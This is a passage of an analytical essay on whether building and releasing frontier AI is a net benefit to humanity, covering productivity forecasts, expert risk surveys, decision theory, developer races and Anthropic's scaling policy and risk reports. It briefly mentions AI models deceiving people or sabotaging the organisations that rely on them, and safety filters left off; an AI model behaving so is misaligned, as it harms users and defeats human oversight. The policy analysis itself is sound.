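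Forecasts of future output differ by far more than these measurement gaps. According to the Canadian bank BMO, the US Congressional Budget Office expects generative AI to add about 0.1 percentage points a year to the growth of total factor productivity, which is output per unit of labour and capital combined. In November 2025, researchers at Anthropic estimated 1.1 points. Over ten years, the economy would become 1 percent larger at the first rate and about 12 percent larger at the second. BMO notes that Anthropic has an interest in high estimates, though Anthropic has since lowered its forecast for labour productivity from 1.8 points a year to between 1.0 and 1.2.

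The data so far do not show who is right. *A New U.S. Productivity Chapter?* (Çakır Melek and Miller, 2026) finds that productivity has grown faster in industries that use more AI. But in their Kansas City Fed (2026) bulletin, differences in AI use account for less than 3 percent of the variation in how much each industry's contribution to national growth has changed. In May, Fortune (2026) reported that the two main measures, labour productivity and total factor productivity, were moving in opposite directions.

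### Breast scans and AI tutors

When Anthropic (2026) polled nearly 52,000 Americans about AI, 48 percent put curing diseases such as cancer among their top three hopes. Anthropic's *Public Benefit Report* (2026) lists some early achievements in health. For example, the World Health Organization's Africa office now produces its report on an Ebola outbreak in under an hour instead of up to a day. But nobody has shown how many patients benefit from the faster reports, and Anthropic chose the examples itself.

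Randomised trials are better evidence. In Sweden, Kristina Lång and colleagues assigned more than 100,000 women either to breast screening with AI support or to the usual reading by two radiologists. Screening with AI found 29 percent more cancers and cut the radiologists' reading work by 44 percent. In results from January 2026, 1.55 women per 1,000 in the AI group developed a cancer between screenings, compared with 1.76 in the other group, a difference that could be due to chance. The result is impressive, but the software only reads scans, so its benefits add to the total for AI without being a reason to release a more powerful chatbot.

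Three randomised trials of AI tutors from 2026 had conflicting results. *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone*, Google DeepMind's study of its own tutor, reported that eight weeks of teacher-led use raised maths scores by 0.26 standard deviations, enough to move an average student up to about the 60th percentile. *One Click Away*, by Oreopoulos and Low, found that Khan Academy's lessons produced small gains in 18 Tennessee middle schools, and that the gains were similar with and without an AI tutor, which students seldom used. *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring*, by Liu and colleagues, found that access to a tutor at an American university lowered final grades by 0.37 standard deviations, enough to move an average student down to about the 36th percentile.

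An average of the three results would not describe any of these classrooms. A tutor's effect probably depends on how teachers and students use it, so estimating the total benefit requires forecasting people's habits as well as the technology.

### How likely is a catastrophe?

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts from 37 countries about 24 kinds of risk from AI. The study used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and can then revise their answers. For each risk within their expertise, the experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, according to how likely they thought each level was by 2030. "Catastrophic" meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial losses.

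The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10 percent chance of catastrophe if companies and governments take no further precautions. The highest estimates were 21.5 percent for AI systems with dangerous capabilities, such as deception or weapons design, and 21 percent for weapons and cyberattacks. With cost-effective precautions, both estimates fell to 12 percent.

These figures are hard to turn into an expected loss. At the American value of $13 million per life, a million deaths are a loss of $13 trillion, 130 times the financial threshold for the same category. A 21.5 percent chance of catastrophe could therefore mean an expected loss of about $21.5 billion or $2.8 trillion, depending on which threshold the experts had in mind, and more if they imagined something worse.

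The figures also can't be used to calculate how likely it is that at least one catastrophe will happen. If 18 risks each had a 10 percent chance, the probability of at least one occurring would be 85 percent if they were independent and 10 percent if they always occurred together. Saeri and colleagues did not ask for this combined probability. They also caution that people who volunteer for surveys about AI risk may be unusually worried about it.

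Estimates of the risk of human extinction vary even more. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, specialists and superforecasters (people with excellent records in short-range forecasting) debated for months and revised their estimates. Other estimates come from the survey of AI researchers that Jones cites, and from individuals such as Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, and Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic. Hubinger's estimate appears in the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #81* (2026).

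| Who | How they gave the estimate | Outcome | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | Tournament, 2022 (median) | Extinction from AI by 2100 | 0.38% |
| AI specialists | Same tournament (median) | Extinction from AI by 2100 | 3% |
| AI researchers | Survey, 2023 (median) | Extinction or similarly severe loss of control | 5% or 10%, depending on the question |
| Hinton | Radio interview, 2024 | Extinction within 30 years | 10–20% |
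| Hubinger | Personal statement, 2026 | Extinction within 10 years | Above 10% |

These people had no past cases from which to calculate a probability. The superforecasters' good record on other questions is some reason to trust them, but they put the chance that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 at 2.3 percent. The specialists put it at 8.6 percent. AI reached gold-medal level in July 2025. When the organisers checked the short-range forecasts, they found no clear link between participants' accuracy and how worried they were about extinction, so the results did not favour either side.

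How much the spread matters depends on what success would be worth. On Jones's assumptions with *η* = 3, unlimited wealth could justify a risk of up to 8 percent, so the gamble is acceptable at the superforecasters' estimate but not at Hubinger's. But every estimate in the table is far below Bostrom's 97 percent limit for someone who expects to gain 1,400 years of life.

### What insiders and outsiders expect

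For *The AI expectations gap*, Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026) asked American adults and Anthropic employees mostly the same questions. Ninety-one percent of the employees expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39 percent of the public. More than half the employees thought AI would be able to do at least 80 percent of their current work by then, compared with 5 percent of American workers.

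The researchers also entered each person's answers into an economic model. According to a Korean summary of the survey, *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), the median answers implied economic growth of 17.1 percent in 2030 for the employees and 5.4 percent for the public. Yet people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and this link was about equally strong in both groups. The two groups seem to disagree more about what AI will be able to do than about how it would affect the economy. The employees use the newest models every day, which is a reason to listen to them, but people who expected little from AI would be unlikely to join Anthropic.

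The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that in spring 2026, 57.5 percent of AI experts, 69.8 percent of superforecasters and 42 percent of the public predicted that AI would have a positive overall effect on the United States over the next 20 years. Stanford HAI (2026) reports that majorities in most countries say AI's benefits outweigh its drawbacks.

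These answers do not show that people think the expected value is positive. Someone who gives AI a 90 percent chance of adding 100 units of welfare and a 10 percent chance of destroying 1,000 would predict a positive effect, although the expected value is −10.

The experts' forecasts can also become outdated quickly. The median expert on the institute's panel predicted that by the end of 2026, AI could complete, with 80 percent reliability, software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours. One model had already reached 3 hours and 6 minutes before the survey closed in May.

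### Effects that nobody can foresee

In 2000, the philosopher James Lenman argued that any estimate of an act's consequences leaves out nearly all of them. He imagined a bandit in ancient Germany who spares a pregnant woman, one of whose distant descendants is Adolf Hitler. A chatbot that keeps a couple talking for an extra minute at bedtime could likewise change which child they conceive, and so change the lives of everyone that child affects. If those later effects are far larger than the foreseeable ones, the foreseeable benefits are weak evidence of whether the total is positive.

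Thorstad also gives the usual reply that such effects cancel out on average. The extra minute is as likely to prevent a future tyrant as to produce one, so this possibility should not affect the decision. In *Cluelessness* (2016), Greaves accepts this reply when there is no more reason to expect one effect than its opposite, but argues that it fails when there are definite reasons to expect large effects in both directions. For example, if a company publishes a powerful model for anyone to run, outside researchers may find its flaws sooner, but rival governments may also build on it and compete harder. Either effect could change the chance of a catastrophe. They need not be equally likely or equally large, so assuming that they cancel would be arbitrary.

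Some philosophers respond by using a range of probabilities instead of a single figure. They count one option as better than another only if it has a higher expected value at every probability in the range. Suppose a model adds 100 units of welfare if all goes well and destroys 1,000 in a catastrophe, and the chance of catastrophe is between 5 and 20 percent. Monitoring would reduce welfare by 5 units and halve that chance.

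| Option | Expected value at 5% | Expected value at 20% |
|---|---|---|
| No release | 0 | 0 |
| Release without monitoring | +45 | −120 |
| Release with monitoring | +67.5 | −15 |

Releasing the model without monitoring is worse than releasing it with monitoring throughout the range. A developer can therefore reject some options, such as unmonitored release, without knowing whether the total is positive, although the range does not settle whether to release the model at all.

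This works less well if monitoring has large long-run effects. A government might later use the same tools to watch its critics, and once the developer allows for that, monitored release may no longer be better at every probability. The philosopher Adam Elga raised another objection in 2010. Suppose one bet pays 15 dollars if a model is dangerous and loses 10 if it is safe, while a second bet pays 15 if it is safe and loses 10 if it is dangerous. Someone whose estimate of the chance of danger is a range from 10 to 80 percent could reasonably refuse each bet, but the two together guarantee a profit of 5 dollars. Defenders of ranges can answer that a sensible person would consider the bets together, though real decisions about AI seldom come in pairs like this.

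### Agreement for incompatible reasons

A government might avoid choosing between the experts' estimates by asking whether everyone affected wants the release. Even if they all do, their reasons matter. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) describes how most people find AI only modestly useful, while many of those who build it fear that it could destroy humanity. People with such different views can agree on a policy because at least one of them is wrong about the facts.

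Suppose Ann has invested her savings in an AI company and Bob is a paralegal. If a new model transforms the economy, Ann gets rich and Bob loses his job. If the model is only a useful tool, Ann's shares collapse and Bob's work becomes easier.

| | Model transforms the economy | Model is a useful tool |
|---|---|---|
| Ann | +10 | −12 |
| Bob | −12 | +10 |
| Total | −2 | −2 |

Ann thinks there is an 80 percent chance of transformation, so she expects to gain 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 12 = 5.6. Bob thinks the chance is 20 percent and also expects to gain 5.6. Both favour the release, although it is certain to do more harm than good. The philosopher and economist Philippe Mongin called this kind of agreement spurious unanimity.

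Harsanyi's theorem does not cover this case, because Ann and Bob disagree about the probabilities. Adding up what each of them expects, using their own probabilities, gives

$$(0.8\,a_1 + 0.2\,b_1) + (0.2\,a_2 + 0.8\,b_2)$$

where *a* and *b* are their utilities, 1 stands for transformation and 2 for a useful tool. Ann's interests count four times as much as Bob's if the model transforms the economy, and a quarter as much if it does not. Expected utility theory does not allow this. It requires society to have one set of probabilities for the outcomes and one set of values, and those values cannot depend on whose prediction comes true.

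Aanund Hylland and Richard Zeckhauser proved in 1979 that this difficulty is general. Suppose a rule combines people's probabilities separately from their values, and adopts any probabilities on which everyone agrees. If it also follows every unanimous preference and satisfies expected utility theory, it must give one person dictatorial power. Mongin showed in 1995 that combining probabilities and values together doesn't help when people differ enough in both. So even if people agreed on how to compare welfare, there may be no acceptable way to combine their judgments of whether AI is a net benefit.

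The unanimity condition is the obvious one to relax. Some economists would object that people are entitled to act on their own beliefs, as they do whenever one person sells a share that another wants to buy. That is a good reason to let Ann and Bob bet with each other, but a weaker reason for a government to tell them that the release will benefit them both.

Itzhak Gilboa, Larry Samuelson and David Schmeidler proposed in 2014 that unanimous support should count only if a single set of probabilities would make everyone expect to gain. Ann would expect to gain only if the chance of transformation were above about 55 percent, and Bob only if it were below about 45 percent, so their agreement fails this test. In an earlier paper, Gilboa, Schmeidler and Dov Samet had proposed following unanimous preferences only where people agree on the relevant probabilities. Under this earlier rule, society's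 probabilities are a weighted average of everyone's. With equal weights, the chance of transformation is 50 percent, and at that probability Ann and Bob each have an expected loss of 1.

Even shared probabilities can mislead. Suppose a model will cause a disaster if and only if it has two separate faults. Ann has found the first fault and thinks there is a 10 percent chance of the second. Bob has found the second and thinks there is a 10 percent chance of the first. Both put the risk of disaster at 10 percent, so any average of their estimates is also 10 percent, but together they know enough to be certain of a disaster. Mongin and Pivato called this problem "complementary ignorance" in 2020. Ann and Bob could solve it by exchanging their reasons as well as their numbers, as the experts in the Delphi study did.

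## Net benefit compared with what?

Even if Ann and Bob exchanged all their reasons and agreed on every probability, they could still disagree about whether a release is a net benefit, because they might compare it with different things. Suppose a developer is about to release a powerful system and, to use invented figures, a catastrophe would reduce welfare by 1,000 units. Each percentage point of risk then lowers expected welfare by 10 units.

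| Course of events | Gains | Risk of catastrophe | Expected total | Net benefit of releasing now, compared with this |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release now | 100 | 8% | +20 | |
| Nobody ever builds it | 0 | 0% | 0 | +20 |
| The developer waits a year | 90 | 6% | +30 | −10 |
| A less careful rival releases it | 100 | 11% | −10 | +30 |
| Release now with stronger safeguards | 95 | 6% | +35 | −15 |

The release is a net benefit on two of the four baselines and a net harm on the other two. These results are consistent, because changing the baseline doesn't change how the five courses of events rank by expected total. But reporting only one of the comparisons can mislead. A developer that compares its release with a world without AI can truthfully announce a net benefit of 20 units, even though stronger safeguards would have added another 15.

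For a decision, the relevant comparison is with the developer's best alternative, and the value of each alternative depends on what everyone else would do. No single company can ensure that nobody ever builds the system. If a rival would release it during the year's wait, waiting is worth −10 rather than +30. Bostrom's comparison of superintelligence with heart surgery likewise depends on how the patient would fare without the operation.

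### "Someone else will build it anyway"

Developers often defend their work with the rival baseline. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that not building AI deprives humanity of its benefits or leaves it to authoritarian powers. The first claim compares building AI with a world without it, and the second with a world where someone else builds it. A company can't take full credit for the benefits under both baselines. In the table, the gains are 100 whether the developer or its rival releases the system, so the developer's advantage of 30 units comes entirely from its lower risk. If another company's AI would have cured the same disease, the first company can take credit only for curing it sooner, more safely or for more people.

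The argument also depends on the rival being close behind and less careful. If the rival needs another two years, stopping allows two years of safety research. If ten companies each say that a less careful one would take their place, the least careful of them must be wrong.

In 1973 the philosopher Bernard Williams described a similar case. George, an unemployed chemist, is offered a job researching chemical and biological weapons, which he opposes. If he refuses, a more zealous chemist will take it. Utilitarians would tell George to accept. Williams thought this ignores people's special responsibility for what they do themselves, as opposed to what they fail to prevent others from doing. A utilitarian can answer that the victims of the weapons won't care who made them.

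Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that a careful company can make its rivals safer, and so reduce the overall risk compared with a world without it, which is a stronger claim than that rivals would be worse. For example, he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and says that these companies then take more interest in those practices. He admits that this works best for the leading company, and that being ahead also speeds up the field.

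Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic's example leads other companies to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better safety, and that even its best practices are "woefully inadequate". Neither writer measures which effect is larger. In the table, the careful developer has an advantage of three percentage points of risk, which would disappear if its presence sped up other developers enough to add three points.

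### Ten developers and one risk

Suppose that ten developers can each build a system that brings humanity 5 units of benefit. If any of them goes ahead, there is a 10 percent chance of a catastrophe that does 1,000 units of harm, and the chance is the same however many go ahead. Each system comes out in five releases worth 1 unit each.

| What someone judges, if everyone else goes ahead | Gains | Added risk | Net benefit |
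|---|---|---|---|
| One release | 1 | none | +1 |
| One developer | 5 | none | +5 |
| Nine developers together | 45 | none | +45 |
| All ten developers together | 50 | 10 points | −50 |

The absolute risk, or the total risk from this kind of system, is 10 percent. The marginal risk, or the risk one developer adds given what the others do, is zero. Each developer can therefore show that its own system does more good than harm, even though humanity would be 50 units better off if all ten stopped.

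If all ten developers cared only about the total net benefit to humanity, stopping together would be stable. A developer that went ahead while the others held back would bring 5 units of benefit and 100 of expected loss, so it would fail its own net-benefit test. The developers would need assurance that the others would stop more than they would need the threat of punishment. But if even one of them is certain to proceed, perhaps for profit, the other nine again face the situation shown in the table.

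The result also depends on the assumption that the developers share a single risk. Suppose instead that each system has its own independent chance of about 1.05 percent of causing the catastrophe, which again comes to 10 percent for all ten. The last developer to proceed now adds about 0.95 percentage points to the total risk, an expected loss of 9.5 units against a gain of 5, so each developer should stop whatever the others do. The shared-risk assumption fits a danger that any one model is enough to create, such as weapon instructions that anyone can download, but it fits poorly when the danger is a company losing control of its own system, because each additional system is another chance for that to happen.

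### Parfit on what people do together

Derek Parfit discussed cases like this in "Five Mistakes in Moral Mathematics", a chapter of *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Two people shoot a man at the same moment, and either bullet alone would have killed him, so neither shooter makes a difference to whether he dies. Parfit thought it absurd to conclude that neither did wrong. In his view, the mistake is to consider only the effects of each act on its own. An act that makes nothing worse can still be wrong because it is one of a set of acts that together harm people. Those responsible are the smallest group who could have prevented the harm by all acting differently. In the shared-risk example, that group is all ten developers.

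Another of the five mistakes is to credit each person with an equal share of what a group achieves. Parfit imagined four people who can rescue a hundred trapped miners by standing on a platform. You could be one of the four, but a fifth person is ready to take your place, and you could save ten other people elsewhere. You should save the ten, even though an equal share of the rescue would be 25 lives, because the miners will survive either way. In this case, "someone else will do it anyway" is a good reason not to join the rescue. Ben Eggleston argued in 2003 that Parfit was inconsistent, because he treats taking part in a joint act as important in the shooting but not in the mine.

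Some philosophers judge each person's act only by its own effects. Frank Jackson held that a group can act wrongly even if each member acts rightly, given what the others do. If everyone on a motorway is driving at 90 miles an hour, one driver who slows to 60 may cause a crash, yet the group is driving too fast. On this view, a developer may be right to continue and equally right to ask for a limit on how fast all developers proceed.

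Individual effects can also justify more caution than they first seem to, because a developer is rarely certain what its rivals will do. Shelly Kagan made this kind of argument in 2011 about shoppers who think that buying one more chicken makes no difference. If a developer in the example proceeds and nobody else would have, the expected loss is 100 units, against a gain of 5. So it should go ahead only if it is more than 95 percent sure that at least one other developer will, and thinking that rivals will probably build the system anyway is not enough.

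### How Anthropic changed its baseline

Anthropic faced this problem when it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary set of rules for managing catastrophic risks. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that "keep risks below acceptable levels". This was a limit on absolute risk, and the main text made no exception for what rivals were doing. Version 3.0 dropped this limit when it took effect on 24 February 2026.

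Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since 8 July and still listed as current on 2 December (Anthropic, 2026), now separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from more demanding recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it "cannot commit to following" alone. Anthropic explains the change as a response to a collective action problem. It argues that if one developer paused while others continued without strong protections, the least careful would set the pace, and the responsible ones would lose their ability to do safety research. It says this situation has not yet arisen.

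The old promise was weaker than it looked. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis published by the research organisation GovAI, point out that a footnote already let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to reach a dangerous level of capability without equivalent ones. They explain that Anthropic used to start from strong safeguards, which it could weaken if rivals did not match them, but now starts from weaker ones, which it will strengthen if rivals strengthen theirs or if it has a clear lead.

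The new policy allows Anthropic to justify going ahead by a "marginal risk analysis", an argument that its own systems add relatively little to the risks "unavoidably posed by other AI systems". In the ten-developer example, the risk from the other nine is unavoidable for each developer but not for the ten together. If Anthropic finds that the absolute risk across the industry is high and relies partly on this argument, its regular public Risk Report must also cover:

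- how its models and safeguards compare with those of its competitors
- how that comparison affected its assessment
- what benefits come from keeping its models or advancing further
- what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation.

Normally the chief executive and the official responsible for the policy approve the report. If marginal risk plays a major role in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, must explicitly approve the report too. Anthropic also promises to acknowledge significant absolute risks even where its contribution is small. Without such a promise, a developer in the example could report only its marginal risk, which would be zero.

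### Commitments that depend on rivals

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) sets out what the company will do in three situations, and version 3.4 repeats the first of them word for word. A "highly capable" model here is one that reaches Anthropic's threshold for automating AI research.

| Situation | Commitment |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has, or will soon have, a highly capable model, and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | Delay as needed until there is a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until Anthropic no longer has a significant lead |
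| Strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can show that catastrophic risk is contained | Match or exceed their overall reduction of risk, and delay as needed to do so |
| Strong evidence that a competitor has a significantly better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

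The first two commitments fit the example well. A developer alone in the lead creates the whole risk, so it should stop. If all its rivals are careful, it should be careful too. But neither commitment covers a close race in which some rivals are careless or nobody can tell how careful they are. That may be the usual case. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that leading American companies "are rarely more than a few months apart". Anthropic says only that in a close race it would strongly consider a pause.

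The first condition may already be relevant. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), Anthropic told American financial regulators on 10 November that it had met its threshold for automated research, based on what it expects from future models. It said it was still evaluating the implications.

### Would keeping the promise have made anyone safer?

Holden Karnofsky, who led Anthropic's rewrite of the policy, thinks the old commitments gave the company bad incentives. Admitting that a model had crossed a high threshold could have required security against the best-resourced governments, and he thought achieving that in time might have required pausing for years. Staff who assessed the risks were therefore under pressure to conclude that the model had not crossed the threshold.

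He also doubts that a pause by one company would lead others to follow. He thinks some companies close behind would treat it as an opportunity. Anthropic would look alarmist, and its rivals would find it easier to raise money and recruit. In the ten-developer example, this means at least one developer will proceed whatever the others do. Karnofsky accepts that pausing alone could be right in some circumstances, but he doesn't think anyone can specify those circumstances well enough in advance to promise a pause. He regards the commitments about competitors as a signal of intentions and does not expect them to solve the coordination problem.

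Williams and Freund agree that the problem is real, but they think that dropping the promise makes Anthropic more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks. In their view, a pause would have been a credible warning because Anthropic would have had to give something up, whereas a report in which Anthropic found the risk too high and still justified deployment would attract less attention. They also fear that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own rules. They argue that if the problem is collective action, Anthropic should be pressing harder for regulation.

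On balance they still prefer the new policy to a promise that Anthropic was unlikely to keep. They point out that keeping the promise and then invoking the footnote would have given the company an incentive to understate its marginal risk. But the new policy creates much the same incentive, since Anthropic can still go ahead by arguing that it adds little risk. The extra approvals are a check on this, although the board and the trustees belong to the company whose decision they are judging. Outside review of the report is required only if the trustees ask for it, or if the report covers highly capable models and Anthropic has removed important information from the public version.

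Nobody has yet seen how the new rules work when the risk is high. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from the company's mid-July models were low. A company that can show its own risks are low doesn't need to argue that its rivals are just as dangerous.

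Anthropic has also slowed down when no promise required it to. On 30 November, Amodei disclosed that the company had put off training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reports that it had also paused the general release of new advanced models. These decisions count against the view that competition makes any delay impossible. But Anthropic can reverse them whenever it likes, so they give little assurance that it will hold back for long to a rival that would stop only if others did.

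## How do AI companies justify building and releasing their models?

AI companies seldom publish an estimate of a model's net benefit. They rely on four kinds of argument, often several in the same document. They weigh benefits against harms, show that a risk is below some threshold, claim that rivals would do worse, or appeal to the company's mission.

Releasing the same model can be justified under one argument but not another. For example, a release might bring 100 units of benefit and carry a 3 percent chance of a disaster causing 1,000 units of harm.

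| Argument | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Weighing | Do the expected gains exceed the expected losses? | Yes: 100 − 30 = +70 |
| Threshold | Is the chance of disaster at most 1 percent? | No |
| Comparison with rivals | Would a rival otherwise release a similar model with a 5 percent chance of disaster? | If so, going ahead is better by 20 |
| Mission | Does the release serve humanity? | That depends on how the directors read the mission |

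A company could justify nearly any release if it could choose its argument after seeing which conclusion each one supports. It therefore matters which argument the company has committed to using.

### Anthropic's "societal cost-benefit test"

Anthropic comes closest to making net benefit an official criterion. It says in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* that it aims to make sure "the benefits of our models exceed their costs" for the world at large. Every three to six months it publishes a Risk Report containing a "risk-benefit determination", in which it must explain whether it believes the benefits justify the risks, and if so why. The policy sets no method for adding up the benefits or comparing them with the risks.

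Anthropic's *Risk Report* of February 2026 was the first under this rule. The company rated four catastrophic risks in words.

| Risk | Rating in February 2026 |
|---|---|
| AI models sabotage the organisations that rely on them | Very low but not negligible |
| Automated research speeds up progress dangerously | Very low |
| Models help small groups make known chemical or biological weapons | Very low but not negligible |
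| Models help better-resourced teams make new ones | Low, with substantial uncertainty |

Anthropic then described the benefits of being a leading AI developer, counting only what it adds beyond the rest of the industry, which is the right comparison. It thinks it can direct AI towards especially useful work, make safety practices cheap enough for other developers to copy, and inform governments and the public about the risks. For example, it gives nonprofits discounts of 70 to 75 percent, and more than 10,000 scientists had used its research connectors in the previous 28 days. These figures measure activity and don't show how many discoveries or healthier patients followed.

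In its two-sentence determination, Anthropic says that the risks are low and that its work so far passes a "societal cost-benefit test", because the work keeps the company "in position to carry out a number of potentially beneficial activities". The main benefit in the test is therefore Anthropic's place at the frontier.

Staying at the frontier can be a benefit even when Anthropic isn't using its position, much as a fire brigade is valuable in a week without fires. The size of the benefit depends on how likely Anthropic is to use its position well and how much good that would do. Suppose a catastrophe would do 1,000 units of harm, and there is a one-in-ten chance that Anthropic's example lowers the probability of the catastrophe by one percentage point. Staying at the frontier then prevents 0.1 × 0.01 × 1,000 = 1 unit of harm in expectation.

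That benefit could disappear if Anthropic also speeds up its rivals, which it acknowledges it may be doing. Other developers can train their models on Claude's answers, copy its methods and raise money more easily because Anthropic has shown that AI sells. Faster progress would leave less time for safety research and regulation, but it might also preserve democracies' lead over authoritarian states. Anthropic says it "isn't obvious" whether acceleration raises or lowers risk, or whether it does more good than harm overall. If Anthropic doesn't know whether one of its largest effects on the world is good or bad, it can't be very confident that its overall effect is positive.

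The test also counts a wider range of benefits than harms. It includes ordinary benefits, such as cheaper software for charities, but leaves out job losses and damage to users' mental health because the policy deals only with catastrophic risks. Anthropic says that it addresses other harms through its usage rules and research. That division is reasonable, but it means that the test does not add up society's gains and losses. The determination also gives no distributional weights and does not identify who receives the benefits and who bears the risks.

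In Anthropic's defence, nobody needs an exact total when the risks are tiny and the benefits are plain. The company says that its account of the benefits may become "more load-bearing" if risks rise. But "very low" could describe a one-in-a-thousand chance of killing eight billion people, which is 8 million expected deaths, or a one-in-a-million chance, which is 8,000. Anthropic explains in a footnote that it sometimes makes rough estimates of expected damages to decide which risks deserve most attention, but its determination contains no such figure.

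### What changed by August

Anthropic's *Risk Report* of August 2026 has the same basic structure but describes more capable models and more mistakes. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a detailed review, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz explains that the company's argument pointed to a "very low" risk from misaligned models, but the company settled on "low" because it had become less certain. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) describes heavy internal use of one of the models, known only as Model 2, for coding and generating data. Since the public cannot use Model 2, its benefits to humanity depend almost entirely on what Anthropic does with the research the model speeds up.

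Anthropic also disclosed that its bioweapon filters had been off in contractor chats, a failure that lasted eleven months according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anthropic had introduced the filters in May 2025, so they must have been off in these chats when it rated the risk from known weapons as very low in February 2026. That rating therefore depended partly on safeguards that were not fully working. The contractors were probably not building weapons, and Anthropic thinks the direct risk was small. Anthropic and Mowshowitz worry more that similar gaps may exist elsewhere.

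According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic still concluded in August that its work passed the cost-benefit test. Its list of benefits now included delaying the release of its Mythos Preview model, refusing to let its models be used for certain kinds of surveillance and autonomous weapons, and supporting state safety laws. The delay is a benefit compared with a rival releasing the same model immediately, but not compared with nobody building it.

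The August report does give some probabilities for new biological weapons. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic put the chance that a given group attempts to make one at 1 to 10 percent, the chance that the attempt succeeds at 1 to 10 percent, and the chance that the weapon is used in the following decade at 5 to 20 percent. Multiplying these figures for ten such groups gives a chance of between 1 in 20,000 and 1 in 50 per decade, the range he reports. He thinks several of the figures are too low, especially the chance of use, given how often dangerous germs have escaped by accident.

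A range this wide matters for decisions about safeguards. In February, Anthropic said that filtering more questions about biology could hold back useful research, and that it was unsure whether reducing the risk from new weapons to a very low level would pass a cost-benefit test. If such a weapon would kill 20 million people, and stricter filters would cut the chance of its use by a hundredth, the filters would save an expected 4,000 lives per decade at the high end of the range and 10 at the low end. If they also delayed medicines that would have saved 500 people, the filters would be well worth having in the first case and harmful in the second, even though the risk could be called "low" in both.

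### Five goals and no total

Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* takes a different approach. Instead of asking whether benefits exceed costs, the company assesses its progress towards five goals, which Anthropic calls pillars:

- solving the technical problems of AI safety
- making safe practices universal, with laws to back them up
- strengthening democracy and global stability
- expanding prosperity and human flourishing
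- sharing the benefits of AI with everyone.

A list of separate goals has an advantage over a single total, because progress on one goal can't hide failure on another. If AI made the world much richer but only a few countries gained, there would be progress on the fourth goal but not the fifth. However, the goals can conflict. Anthropic advises governments on export controls, which restrict the sale of advanced chips to some countries. These controls may help democracies stay ahead, as the third goal requires, while slowing the spread of AI's benefits to people elsewhere. Without a rule for weighing one goal against another, the list doesn't determine whether the controls are good for humanity.

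Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, writes in the foreword that she would not expect anyone to take the company's progress "on faith", and she gives examples. Defenders used Claude to find more than 33,000 serious security flaws in widely used software. In Burkina Faso, an aid organisation used it to turn clinic registers into dashboards, which showed that more than 6,000 women had come for prenatal care but only 1,762 had given birth with a health worker present. The dashboards are useful, but the women benefit only if the organisation finds out why so many gave birth without a health worker and does something about it.

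Anthropic has also committed 5 percent of its shares to a new fund, subject to stockholder approval (*Investing in the public benefit*, 2026). The board may add another 2 percent for every 50 percent rise in the company's value above a set baseline. If the baseline were $1 trillion, the initial 5 percent would be worth $50 billion. After a 50 percent rise, the fund could hold 7 percent of $1.5 trillion, or $105 billion.

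The fund could turn some hypothetical compensation into real payments, since Anthropic mentions help for workers displaced by AI and payments to particular groups. But Anthropic will own the fund outright, and the fund shares two weaknesses of the windfall clause. Nobody who loses out is guaranteed a payment, and competition between AI companies could leave the fund with little money.

### What directors owe the public

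Anthropic and OpenAI are both public benefit corporations. Under Delaware law, the directors of such a company must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people whom the company materially affects, and a public benefit named in its charter. Anthropic's original 2021 charter named the "cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity" (Willison, 2026). The present charter refers to humanity's "long-term benefit", which is a little clearer about the period but no clearer about whose interests count or how much weight they get.

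The law professor Stavros Gadinis uses Elon Musk's 2022 purchase of Twitter to explain the legal difference. Even if Twitter's directors had thought Musk was the wrong person to run a public forum, his offer was so high that rejecting it would have breached their duty to shareholders. Directors of a public benefit corporation could also have considered the public's interest. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, reports that experts think Anthropic still has wide leeway in how it measures the benefit.

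Delaware law adds to that leeway. Courts generally accept how directors balance competing interests if the directors were informed, had no personal interest in the matter, and made a decision that a sensible person could approve. Only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue over how directors strike that balance. Someone who lost a job or a child because of an AI system would have to rely on other laws. The corporate form therefore allows directors to put humanity ahead of profit but rarely forces them to.

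### OpenAI's mission and its thresholds

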